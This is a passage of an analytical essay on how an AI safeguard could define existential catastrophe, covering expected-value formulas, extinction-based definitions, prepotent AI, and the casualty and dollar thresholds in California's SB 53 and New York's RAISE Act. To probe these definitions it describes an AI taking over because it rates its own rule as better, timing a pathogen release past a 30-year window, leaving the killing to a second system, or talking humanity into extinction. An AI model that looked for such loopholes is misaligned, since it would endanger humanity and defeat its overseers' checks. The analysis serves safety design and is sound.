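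Writers have not agreed on α either. *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. A reader's comment below it sets the threshold at futures less than 10% as good as they would otherwise have been, which corresponds to an α of 0.9. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that counting low-value futures alongside extinction makes it unclear how much welfare must be lost. Even if designers simply chose a number for α, the AI would still have to produce the values that go into the formula.

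### Small steps and second catastrophes

The benchmark is the loss that extinction would cause at the time, so it shrinks as the future gets worse. For example, four events might each halve the expected value of the future, from 70 to 35, then 17.5, 8.75 and finally about 4.4. None of them destroys 90% of what extinction would destroy at the time, so at α = 0.9 none is an existential catastrophe, although together they destroy 94% of the original value. Treated as a single event, the four would be an existential catastrophe. An AI that checked its plans one step at a time could therefore do enormous damage without failing the test, so its designers would have to choose in advance the point from which losses are measured.

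The moving benchmark can also make a small loss count. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters the totalitarian regime and later loses its last hope of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes, because the second event removes most of the value that was left. But the hope of escape makes up most of the remaining value only for someone who thinks life under the regime is worth almost nothing. In the invented example, closing the escape route lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%. If life under the regime were worth 0.1 instead of 5, the expected value before the route closed would be about 1.1, and closing it would remove 91% of that.

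Expected value can also fall a long way even if nothing is destroyed. Greaves considers a possible development that would make the future much better, though even without it the future would be much better than extinction. If the development is neither very likely nor very unlikely, getting it may count as a eucatastrophe and missing it as a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that settling space would make the future worth 1,000, that staying on Earth would make it worth 50, and that each is equally likely. The expected value is 525, and it falls to 50 if humanity stays on Earth, a loss of just over 90%.

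Greaves notes that one might deny that this is a catastrophe, because never settling space is not really an event. But an event that made settlement much less likely could still count, and a treaty to remain on Earth might be such an event. The formula would then count the treaty as a catastrophe even if everyone had freely signed it, which is the same false alarm that Bostrom's stagnation clause produces.

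The result in that example depends mostly on the number 1,000. Someone who thinks that settling space would make the future worth 60 instead of 50 would calculate a loss of about 9%, which is not a catastrophe at any α that Greaves considers.

### Causing a disaster and learning of one

"Given that C happens" can mean two things, which lead to different verdicts. Greaves separates them with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows. Then the public finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only revealed that it was permanent.

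The usual way to calculate a probability "given C" is conditioning, which means discarding every possible world in which C does not happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that before the discovery, people think there is a 25% chance that the regime is permanent. Suppose also that the future is worth 4 if the regime is permanent and 64 if it isn't, so the expected value is 49. In nearly every world where people find convincing proof that the regime is permanent, it is. Conditioning on the discovery therefore lowers the expected value to about 4, a loss of 92%, so under the formula, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

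With imaging, one instead works out what would happen if C came about. One takes each possible world in which C does not happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would result if C happened there. Finding proof that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the probability of worlds with a fragile regime moves to worlds where the regime is still fragile and people have found misleading evidence. The chance of permanence stays at 25% and the expected value stays at 49, so no expected value is lost. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason. Decision theorists use the same distinction to separate an action that causes a good outcome from one that is merely a sign of it.

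Carlsmith raises a similar problem about bad news. If existential catastrophe means a drastic fall in expected value, and expected value depends on what someone believes, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe. Imaging seems to avoid this problem too, because learning the size of the universe does not change it.

Greaves does not think it would matter much if the discovery counted as a catastrophe. People would have no reason to try to prevent it, since there is probably no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. That defence is weaker for an AI with a strict rule against causing catastrophes. Such a rule gives no weight to the good news, so the AI might refuse to help anyone investigate the regime, or the size of the universe, in case they found out something terrible. Its designers would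 therefore have good reason to use imaging, which requires knowledge of causes but not of values.

### Whose probabilities count

An expected value also depends on where the probabilities come from. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Greaves points out that if these are the chances given by fundamental physics, and physics is deterministic, then the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event could change the future's expected value. One could instead use the chances found in less fundamental theories. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But then someone has to specify whether the chances come from chemistry, biology, psychology or the social sciences.

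Greaves is inclined to use evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. They depend on who is judging and when, which creates a puzzle about past catastrophes. Suppose everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took power that year. In 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so taking it into account again changes nothing, and the formula shows no loss. Greaves suggests asking whether the takeover was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. An AI would need the same instruction, because otherwise it could take power, use its current evidence, and conclude that its rule caused no loss.

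Carlsmith also wants a definition to set a standard for the thinking behind the probabilities. He would like "I'm 50% confident that this event would be an existential catastrophe" to mean something like "I'm 50% confident that I would be convinced of it after thinking for six months". Without such a standard, the speaker is only guessing at their own present opinion.

One could avoid some of these questions by counting only the value that an event actually destroys. Greaves regards this as a reasonable alternative, but nobody could be sure that a takeover was an existential catastrophe until they knew how long it had lasted. Oddly, even helping a stranger across the road would seem to have been an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed which people were born later and one of them became a dictator whose regime never ended. An AI that has to choose an action now would still have to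 rely on a forecast.

Although these problems are hard, they are mostly about facts and reasoning, and a very capable AI might handle them better than people do. But it could forecast very well without knowing whether life under the regime is worth 5 or 30.

### When extinction is not the worst case

The formula uses extinction as a fixed standard of badness. Greaves adopts this as a simplifying assumption and warns that the definition will pick out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Several ethical views imply that it would not be, or make this doubtful.

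According to the total view in population ethics, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Extinction is then a huge loss if future lives would be mostly good, because it prevents so many of them. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born cannot be worse off, so it is less clear on these views why extinction would be so bad, apart from its effects on those alive at the time. Some philosophers give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and may think that an empty world is better than one containing both. Others argue that humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement, even on the total view.

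The formula can fail badly when the expected value of the future is negative. Suppose an evaluator puts that value at −20 and the value of extinction at 0. With α at 0.9, an event is an existential catastrophe if the loss of expected value is greater than −18. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that improves the future from −20 to −10, because its loss is −10. Extinction has a loss of −20, which is less than −18, so it doesn't count. An AI using these values would classify every event as an existential catastrophe unless it raised expected value by at least 18, as extinction would.

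The formula can also fail before the benchmark turns negative. If the expected value of the future is 1, an event that lowers it by 0.95 is an existential catastrophe, although the same loss would be minor to someone who values the future at 70.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes one way that someone who doesn't dislike humanity could assign its survival a negative expected value. Suppose there is a limit to how good the world can be, and that a happy civilisation in one solar system already comes close to it. Badness has no such limit, since one can always add more suffering. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, and a civilisation that used them all to produce misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gives that outcome a probability above one in 10²² must then conclude that survival has negative expected value. The essay presents this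 as a problem for such theories. Most people would probably give up the theory rather than accept the conclusion, but a designer who had given an AI this theory could not reconsider it so easily.

A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the far future could contain large numbers of lives worse than death, because people who preferred to die could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for beings that somebody creates and torments to threaten altruists. A tyrant who wanted people to suffer could presumably also stop them from dying, so the argument is a reason to think a negative future less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

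Greaves thinks that people who don't regard extinction as very bad can still use the concept of existential catastrophe, for example to describe a permanent tyranny, but would need a different benchmark. The right benchmark would depend on why they hold that view. Someone concerned about the harm that humans do to animals could set it by the value of human lives alone. This seems workable for a philosopher who knows which view they hold, but an AI would first need to know which view to use, so changing the benchmark adds another value judgement.

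### The same event under different theories of value

Even people who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree about everything short of it. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, pictures the future as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment as the height. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, or

V = average value per year × number of years

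The meaning of the height depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is the amount of happiness at that moment minus the amount of suffering. Others might subtract something for inequality, or add something for art, knowledge or the natural environment. The method works only if value is roughly measurable and belongs to particular times. It therefore suits the total view, some person-affecting views, and a version of the average view that adds up the average wellbeing at each moment. It doesn't suit a theory based on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because that average doesn't divide into separate contributions from each year.

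One of Greaves's candidates for an existential catastrophe is extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without hastening human extinction. In an invented example, the population falls from 10 billion to 500 million through lower birth rates and stays there. Everyone is as happy as before, and humanity lasts just as long. On the total view, 95% of the future's value is lost, which makes this an existential catastrophe at α = 0.9. Given the same facts, no value is lost on the version of the average view that fits Ord's curve, because the curve's height has not changed. On both views, extinction would be a great loss, because the curve would stop.

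Ord adds that the method covers only considerations of value. If personal freedom or unbreakable moral rules matter in some other way, the area under the curve leaves them out. Greaves's formula would leave them out too. A regime that enslaved everyone but kept them cheerful with drugs might cause very little loss of value under a theory that counted only happiness.

One response is to treat existential catastrophe as several separate endpoints. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses three: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of restoring it. The paper does not weigh these against each other on a single scale, so an AI using them would not need to compare the value of a tyranny with that of an empty planet. But it would still have to judge which kinds of influence are "meaningful",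 and the paper later defines existential risk from AI by the loss of humanity's potential.

### Whether an AI takeover must be a catastrophe

Carlsmith's report applies these ideas to the event that a safeguard on AI most needs to catch. He breaks the case for concern into six steps. The last is that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly all humans against their will. He gives this step a probability of 95%, assuming the earlier steps have happened. He does not treat it as true by definition, because someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future would consider humanity's disempowerment a much smaller loss.

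One ground for such optimism that Carlsmith discusses is that very intelligent minds might all converge on the same goals because those goals are objectively right. He finds this a poor reason, arguing that an AI built to lose at chess would not realise, as it became more intelligent, that it ought to win. He leaves open the possibilities that the AI systems might be conscious and happy, or might share some human values. He thinks sharing power with AI may even be the right path for humanity, provided that people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing.

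This openness makes sense for a philosopher, but it is a serious weakness in a safeguard. In the invented example, the future is worth 70. An AI with the wrong goals might consider taking over the world and judge, by its own standards, that the future under its rule would be worth 90. Under the formula, this is a gain of 20, so the AI can take over without breaking a rule against existential catastrophes. A better forecast would not help, because the AI may be right about everything that will happen. It would have to use human values in place of its own to get the correct answer, but the safeguard was meant for the case where its designers had failed to give it those values.

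## Extinction as the whole definition

A designer who worries that an AI might approve of its own takeover could define catastrophe as human extinction and nothing else. The AI would then only have to work out whether any people will survive, and its opinion of a future without them would not affect the answer.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, centered a survey of 29 research directions on extinction. They chose it over global catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete, because people broadly agree that it matters, and because they wanted to avoid digressions about what counts as a global catastrophe. They also set aside the larger aim of proving that an AI benefits humanity, because people's preferences are ill-defined, change, and conflict. They thought it might be easier to agree on which scenarios are extinctions,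 or at least on avoiding all of them.

They were choosing a focus for researchers. A rule for an AI to apply has to be more precise, so several questions they could reasonably leave open need answers.

### Prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as humanity has so far, and humanity could not stop the transformation. This means that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Altering the course of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

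An AI could be prepotent without being better than people at everything. A virus can kill a far more intelligent organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Similarly, an AI could overwhelm civilisation if it copied itself and consumed resources fast enough. Critch and Krueger also mention AI that outperforms the world's scientists and engineers, and AI that manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources.

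Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI system "misaligned" if it is "unsurvivable", meaning that its deployment would bring about conditions under which the human species cannot survive. Researchers normally use "misaligned" for an AI that fails to act in accordance with somebody's values, so this definition replaces a value-laden idea with a largely physical one. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and fairly narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines can work under the ocean and on Mars. Critch and Krueger argue that a system that keeps transforming the planet will probably violate one of these requirements eventually, unless people make a serious effort to prevent it.

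An AI could check most of the requirements with instruments. For example, it can measure the oxygen in the air without knowing why people value it. Deciding whether a transformation is as "significant" as the industrial revolution is harder, and raises the same problems as any other impact measure. But a designer who only wants to rule out unsurvivable systems can skip that comparison, because Critch and Krueger treat every unsurvivable system as prepotent.

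The definition's timing also suits a safeguard, because a system counts as unsurvivable once humanity loses the ability to prevent its own extinction, which could be decades before the last person dies.

### The definition in US law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 also defines existential risk briefly, as the potential for human extinction. Its list of definitions, in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, does not define "human" or "extinction". The list defines the joint term "global catastrophic and existential threats" much more loosely, to include threats that may destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation, even if they could not kill everyone.

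The narrow definition affects what officials can conclude. Willis and colleagues used it in the first federal assessment under the Act and, according to The Honest Broker, did not identify climate change as an existential risk. Greaves thinks extreme climate change could qualify without killing everyone. She and the assessors could agree on every fact about the climate and still disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk.

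Evidence can at least help settle whether something could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND Corporation scientist uses simple mathematics to argue that this would be harder for AI than many people believe. Nobody could calculate in the same way whether a future is "desirable".

### When extinction is premature

Greaves begins with the simplest definition, in which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She then makes two corrections. One is to add the word "premature" so that only an early extinction counts, because the universe will eventually become unable to support life and humanity will die out whatever anyone does.

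The word "premature" can bring values back into the definition, as it does if it means "before humanity has done what it ought to do". Bostrom avoids this by using technological maturity as the milestone, but many people would choose a different one. One could also call any extinction premature if it comes earlier than physics requires. Applying this definition takes no moral judgement, but if a civilisation flourished for a trillion years and then decided to end, its end would count as a catastrophe.

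Congress avoided the problem by setting a period in the U.S. Code, which requires expert estimates of the risk "in the next 30 years". The choice of 30 years presumably reflects somebody's values, but the experts don't need to consult those values again to make their estimates.

A fixed period is riskier in a rule for an AI, because a plan can outlast it. If the rule covers only extinctions completed within 30 years, an AI could sterilise everyone today without breaking it, because the youngest people would still be alive at the deadline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the loss of reproductive viability from completed extinction, since the step from one to the other depends on biology and the survivors' technology. The rule could instead test for the event that makes extinction unavoidable, as the Act's phrase "an outcome that would result in" extinction suggests. Even then,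 an AI could avoid breaking the rule by setting a pathogen to escape in year 31.

The designer would do better to cover everything the AI does, however late the effects arrive. The word "premature" then matters much less, because the AI will not cause the heat death of the universe. The AI has to compare the date humanity would die out if the AI took an action with the date it would die out otherwise, and the designer has to say how large a difference matters. Forecasting these dates is extremely difficult, but it is not a moral question.

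### Successors

Greaves also thinks it would be no cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved until biologists no longer classified them as *Homo sapiens*. Replacement by enhanced posthumans, AI or some other species need not be a catastrophe either, if the successors have the properties that make humans special from an impartial point of view. She names sentience, which gives humans a high capacity for well-being, and intelligence, which has let them develop technology and might let them settle space. She does not require the successors to live on Earth, since location has no moral importance in itself. Unrelated aliens elsewhere don't count as successors, because their existence would not undo the loss of humanity.

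Greaves's best extinction-based definition is therefore "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". None of these words expresses approval, but she chose them by asking what matters morally. That alone is no objection, but an AI applying the definition would have to decide how much intelligence and sentience is enough. Chimpanzees originate on Earth and have some of both, so on a literal reading, killing every human would not meet the definition if chimpanzees survived. Greaves plainly intends a higher level. A designer could specify the required intelligence with a descriptive test, such as the ability to develop science, but nobody has an instrument that measures sentience.

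*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) reports that some writers instead require successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. An AI applying that condition would have to make a moral judgement, and in the most important case it would be judging its own merits as humanity's replacement.

Torres argues that the ambiguity hides a deep disagreement. Most people take "human extinction" to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Many futurists include any successors in "humanity", even entirely nonbiological ones. So two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other would welcome its replacement by something "superior". Torres calls the second view a kind of pro-extinctionism and considers it widespread in the technology sector, but gives no figures. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher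 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers either on what the term means.

The same division appears in public arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. Some speakers expect superintelligent AI to protect humanity from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Another argument is that AI would spread life beyond Earth and carry human knowledge and DNA into space, preserving something of humanity even if everyone on Earth died. People who make either argument could sign a statement against extinction. Critch and Krueger's point that people agree about extinction is therefore weaker than it looks, at least where something replaces humanity.

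Critch and Krueger left the meaning of "human" open. They mention a future in which digital emulations of human minds keep running after the last biological human has died, and suspect that whether emulations count as human makes little difference to most current approaches to safety. That may be right for choosing research projects, but an AI that counted emulations as human could scan everyone's brain, destroy the original against the person's will, and conclude that humanity had not gone extinct.

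The strict biological reading seems best for a safeguard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses it, defining extinction as the point when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Stored DNA and emulations don't count as living members. An AI could apply this definition using genetics, without a theory of moral status. Borderline individuals, such as the frozen brain, would matter only if the AI kept nobody else. The drawback is a false alarm if everyone freely chose to become something new, because the AI would have to refuse to help. This would matter little over 30 years but may matter a lot over a million.

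### Extinction that people choose

Even people who mean the same thing by extinction disagree about why it would be bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Two people would probably agree that it would be bad if a pandemic killed everyone, but one may be thinking only of the suffering and the roughly 8 billion lives cut short, while the other may care even more about the people who would never exist. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasts another ten million years.

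The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would rule out all future people.

For most purposes a safety designer can ignore this dispute. Both people in Torres's example want the AI not to release the pandemic, and their values affect only why they want this. The dispute matters when Going Extinct does no harm. For example, an AI might convince everyone, by argument alone, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out peacefully about a century later. Someone who objects only to the suffering and early deaths may have no complaint, but someone who agrees with Parfit would think that almost everything that makes extinction terrible had still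 happened.

An AI that did this would pass Critch and Krueger's test. They point out that humanity could die out willingly on a planet that remained survivable, even though people could have prevented their extinction at every step. They recognise that this may be very important but do not focus on it. They advise readers who care about the distinction to read "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction" in some places.

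An AI would need to know a lot about human values to apply the word "involuntary". Someone would have to judge whether the AI had persuaded people or manipulated them, as with the adviser who changed people's minds about privacy.

A designer could avoid this judgement by forbidding the AI to cause human extinction, whether or not people are willing. The AI would then have to refuse to help even if humanity reached a considered and unanimous decision to die out. Such a decision is very unlikely, and manipulation by a powerful AI is a much more realistic danger, so this false alarm seems acceptable.

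### What it is to bring extinction about

The rule still needs a definition of what counts as causing an outcome. Critch and Krueger ask whether System A has brought about unsurvivable conditions if it builds System B, and System B makes the Earth unsurvivable. They leave the question open, but say that any scientific claim that a system will not "bring about" such conditions has to settle on a definition to be meaningful. In another example, one group deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning development but lacks one crucial ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability. The system learns from the algorithm and becomes prepotent, and arguably neither group is solely responsible.

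If "bring about" covers every causal chain, it includes trivial acts, such as helping someone across the road when that happens to lead to a dictator. Greaves considers counting only the harm that is part of the event itself. For example, we call the Boxing Day Tsunami a catastrophe partly because we regard the deaths as part of it. She rejects this restriction for existential catastrophes because most of what they destroy lies in the long-term future. This restriction would also be dangerous in a safeguard, because System A could leave the killing to System B.

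She also considers requiring the causal chain to be reasonably predictable, or robust to small changes in the starting conditions. This works better because it excuses the person who helped a stranger across the road, but not an AI that builds a second system expecting it to kill everyone. An AI could apply either condition without knowing what people want.

Omissions are harder to handle. Suppose an AI could deflect an approaching asteroid but does nothing. If letting people die counts as causing their extinction, the AI has a reason to seize control of anything that might ever kill everyone, including governments with nuclear weapons. If it doesn't count, the AI is free to let the asteroid hit. The designer can settle this in advance, and would probably have to accept the second option because the first is so dangerous.

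### Survivors

These repairs leave the definition's largest gap, which is that it excludes an event that kills billions of people if a small population survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people live in widely separated places, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and may be able to adapt after their institutions collapse. An AI that devastated global institutions would need some further means to eliminate everyone. This makes extinction less likely, but a rule that forbids only extinction permits almost every disaster.

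Greaves turns away from extinction-based definitions for this reason. They exclude permanent tyranny, and they also exclude a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, even if advanced civilisation never returns. A capable AI could obey a rule against causing extinction by keeping a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, and still use the rest of the planet as it liked.

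Critch and Krueger's wider concept, prepotence, would cover that AI because the people in the habitat could not stop it. Critch and Krueger also ask why anyone would risk building prepotent AI when highly beneficial AI need not be prepotent. A ban on prepotence would protect far more than a ban on extinction, but it would also prohibit an unstoppable transformation that everyone welcomed. It would not cover a human tyrant who ruled through an obedient AI, because an AI is prepotent only if no group of people could stop it even if they all agreed to, and a group that included the tyrant could stop this one.

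### Survival, capacity and agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, deals with the survivors by adding irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment to extinction as endpoints. It describes the state of humanity with three components:

state = (biological survival, civilisational capacity, meaningful human agency)

The paper argues that deaths alone cannot measure severity. A large, healthy population might have permanently lost all influence over its future, while the survivors of a war with extraordinary casualties might still be able to rebuild. Humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it reaches any of the three endpoints.

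To check for this, an AI needs a joint forecast. For example, if the chances of avoiding the endpoints are 90%, 80% and 70%, the chance of avoiding all three is about 50% only if they are independent. The paper doesn't assume independence, and without it the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. When every available plan carries some risk, picking the one with the lowest total probability of catastrophe also involves a hidden value judgement. It treats a permanent loss of agency as exactly as bad as extinction, and somebody has to decide whether that is right.

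Biological survival is the easiest component to measure without knowing human values, since the AI only has to find out whether people are alive. But the paper classifies extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. If successors could carry on those prospects, an assessor would need to define what counts as continuity with humanity.

Civilisational capacity is partly measurable. The paper sets no numerical threshold, so assessors have to name the functions they care about, measure how much of each has been lost, and say what would count as sufficient restoration. A designer could do this in advance with a list of functions such as food production, electricity and medical knowledge. But the paper says that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people have the capacity for a "viable" civilisation. With a list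 based on the present, a simpler society that was doing well could be wrongly classed as not having recovered. An AI without a list would need its own view of what makes a society viable, which is hard to separate from a view of what makes one worth having.

Assessing human agency depends most heavily on values. The paper represents agency with a number from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but describes the scale as uncalibrated. It acknowledges that the assessment involves "normative judgments" about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. An AI could count the decisions that people have delegated to machines, but delegating control of traffic lights is not equivalent to delegating control of an army. The total also wouldn't distinguish a world in which everyone has some say from one in which a single family has all of it.

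Lost capacity and lost agency also count only if the loss is permanent. The paper points out that neither a society's failure to recover by a certain date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that it never will. Permanence is a factual matter, but an AI would have to judge it centuries ahead, and an AI that wanted to excuse a takeover could nearly always argue that people might still regain control.

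## Thresholds of deaths and dollars in law and policy

California and New York define a catastrophe from AI by a number of casualties and an amount of property damage. A rule based on such thresholds would forbid an AI from killing billions of people while keeping a few thousand alive, which a rule against extinction permits. The AI also wouldn't have to forecast whether humanity will ever recover.

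### California's definition

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

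- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes some risks even if they meet these conditions. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, is not a loss of property.

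SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't prohibit anyone from releasing a model that poses such a risk. Company staff, officials and lawyers will therefore apply the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. An AI would need a more precise definition, but the Act is a good test of how far a numerical threshold can define catastrophe.

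### How legislators chose the numbers

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. That draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing.

Halving the number of people widened the definition, but other changes narrowed it. If a criminal gang closely supervises a model during a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property, the attack probably falls outside the enacted definition, because a human was in charge. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the exclusions for public information, equity and federal activity among the changes.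 The final definition is partly a product of bargaining, so it is not a reliable guide to what California considers a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original Act defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. An amendment dropped the prohibition and replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". The amendment was signed on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition, in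 the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's almost word for word, including the exclusions.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no numerical threshold, only the looser test of significant harm or a setback to civilisation, so the experts who carried out the assessment under the Act had to look elsewhere for one. In a passage that The Honest Broker quotes, they wrote that there was no accepted threshold for a global catastrophic health risk from climate change. They mentioned a report that used the death of 25% of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide, and concluded that climate change would not reach that level even over a century. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, they might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

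According to Baum's (2009) review, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophe as an event that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 20 million |
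| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | 10 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 20 million |
| US Act of 2022 | no number | no number | none |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | roughly 10 million dead | roughly $10 trillion | 1 million |

Bostrom and Ćirković's death threshold is 200,000 times California's. Much of the difference arises because they were writing about global disasters, while a state has reason to care about any local accident with many casualties. For a safeguard on an AI, a lower threshold is safer but will produce more false alarms.

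### The values behind the numbers

The last column of the table divides each dollar threshold by the number of people. In SB 53, $1 billion of damage counts the same as 50 casualties, or $20 million a person. Legislators doubled this rate when they cut the number of people from 100 to 50 and left the dollar figure unchanged. The 2008 rate is a twentieth of that. The comparisons are rough because the state laws count serious injuries along with deaths, and there is no sign that anyone in California set out to choose a rate. But an AI applying SB 53's thresholds would treat a plan that might injure 60 people and one that might destroy $1.2 billion of property as equally forbidden, so in practice it would be using a rate of exchange between people and money.

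SB 53 also doesn't add deaths and property damage together. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. If each death is counted as $20 million, the combined loss is $1.7 billion, well over the $1 billion threshold.

Definitions also differ in which losses they include. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and property damage, but not harm to privacy, political freedom or any part of nature that nobody owns. A definition that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2022 also covers disruption that severely affects the environment, national morale or government functions.

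SB 53 counts all casualties equally, wherever they live, but it counts property by price, which gives more weight to the losses of the rich. A fire would reach $1 billion by destroying about 1,000 houses worth $1 million each or 100,000 houses worth $10,000 each. Because of the exclusion for the federal government, whether the same number of deaths counts also depends on who was using the model.

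All of these judgements come before anyone applies the definition. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider every year which models and companies it should cover, but doesn't require the same review of the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### What it takes to apply the line

Once people have chosen a threshold of deaths or dollars, applying it takes mostly facts. Two evaluators who disagree about how much life under a dictatorship is worth will still count the same number of deaths after an explosion. An AI could also count those deaths without knowing why people think explosions are bad.

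A number is also clearly better than the adjectives that AI companies often use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause "severe harm". The reviewers found no definition of the term and had to set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100–1000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

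Still, several terms in SB 53 require more than counting, including "serious injury", which the Act doesn't define. If an AI secretly and painlessly sterilised everyone in a city, most of the victims would call it a serious injury, yet a man who has a vasectomy undergoes a similar change and is glad of it. To tell the two cases apart, an AI has to know that people care about being able to have children, and whether each person consented. A designer could cover the first point with a list of injuries, such as the loss of a limb, sight or fertility. The AI would then only have to find out about consent, which is a much smaller question than what makes a life go well. But no list will be complete, and mental harm is especially hard to list. For example, it is unclear whether the list should include the noticeable change in a patient's emotional state caused by Arbital's cancer drug.

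The phrase "materially contribute" in SB 53 raises a different problem, because it concerns causes. If terrorists already have a chemist and a laboratory, and an AI helps them finish a nerve agent a week early, someone has to estimate what they would have done without the AI and then decide whether that much help is material. The estimate is a difficult factual question, but materiality is a matter of degree, and SB 53 does not specify how much help is enough.

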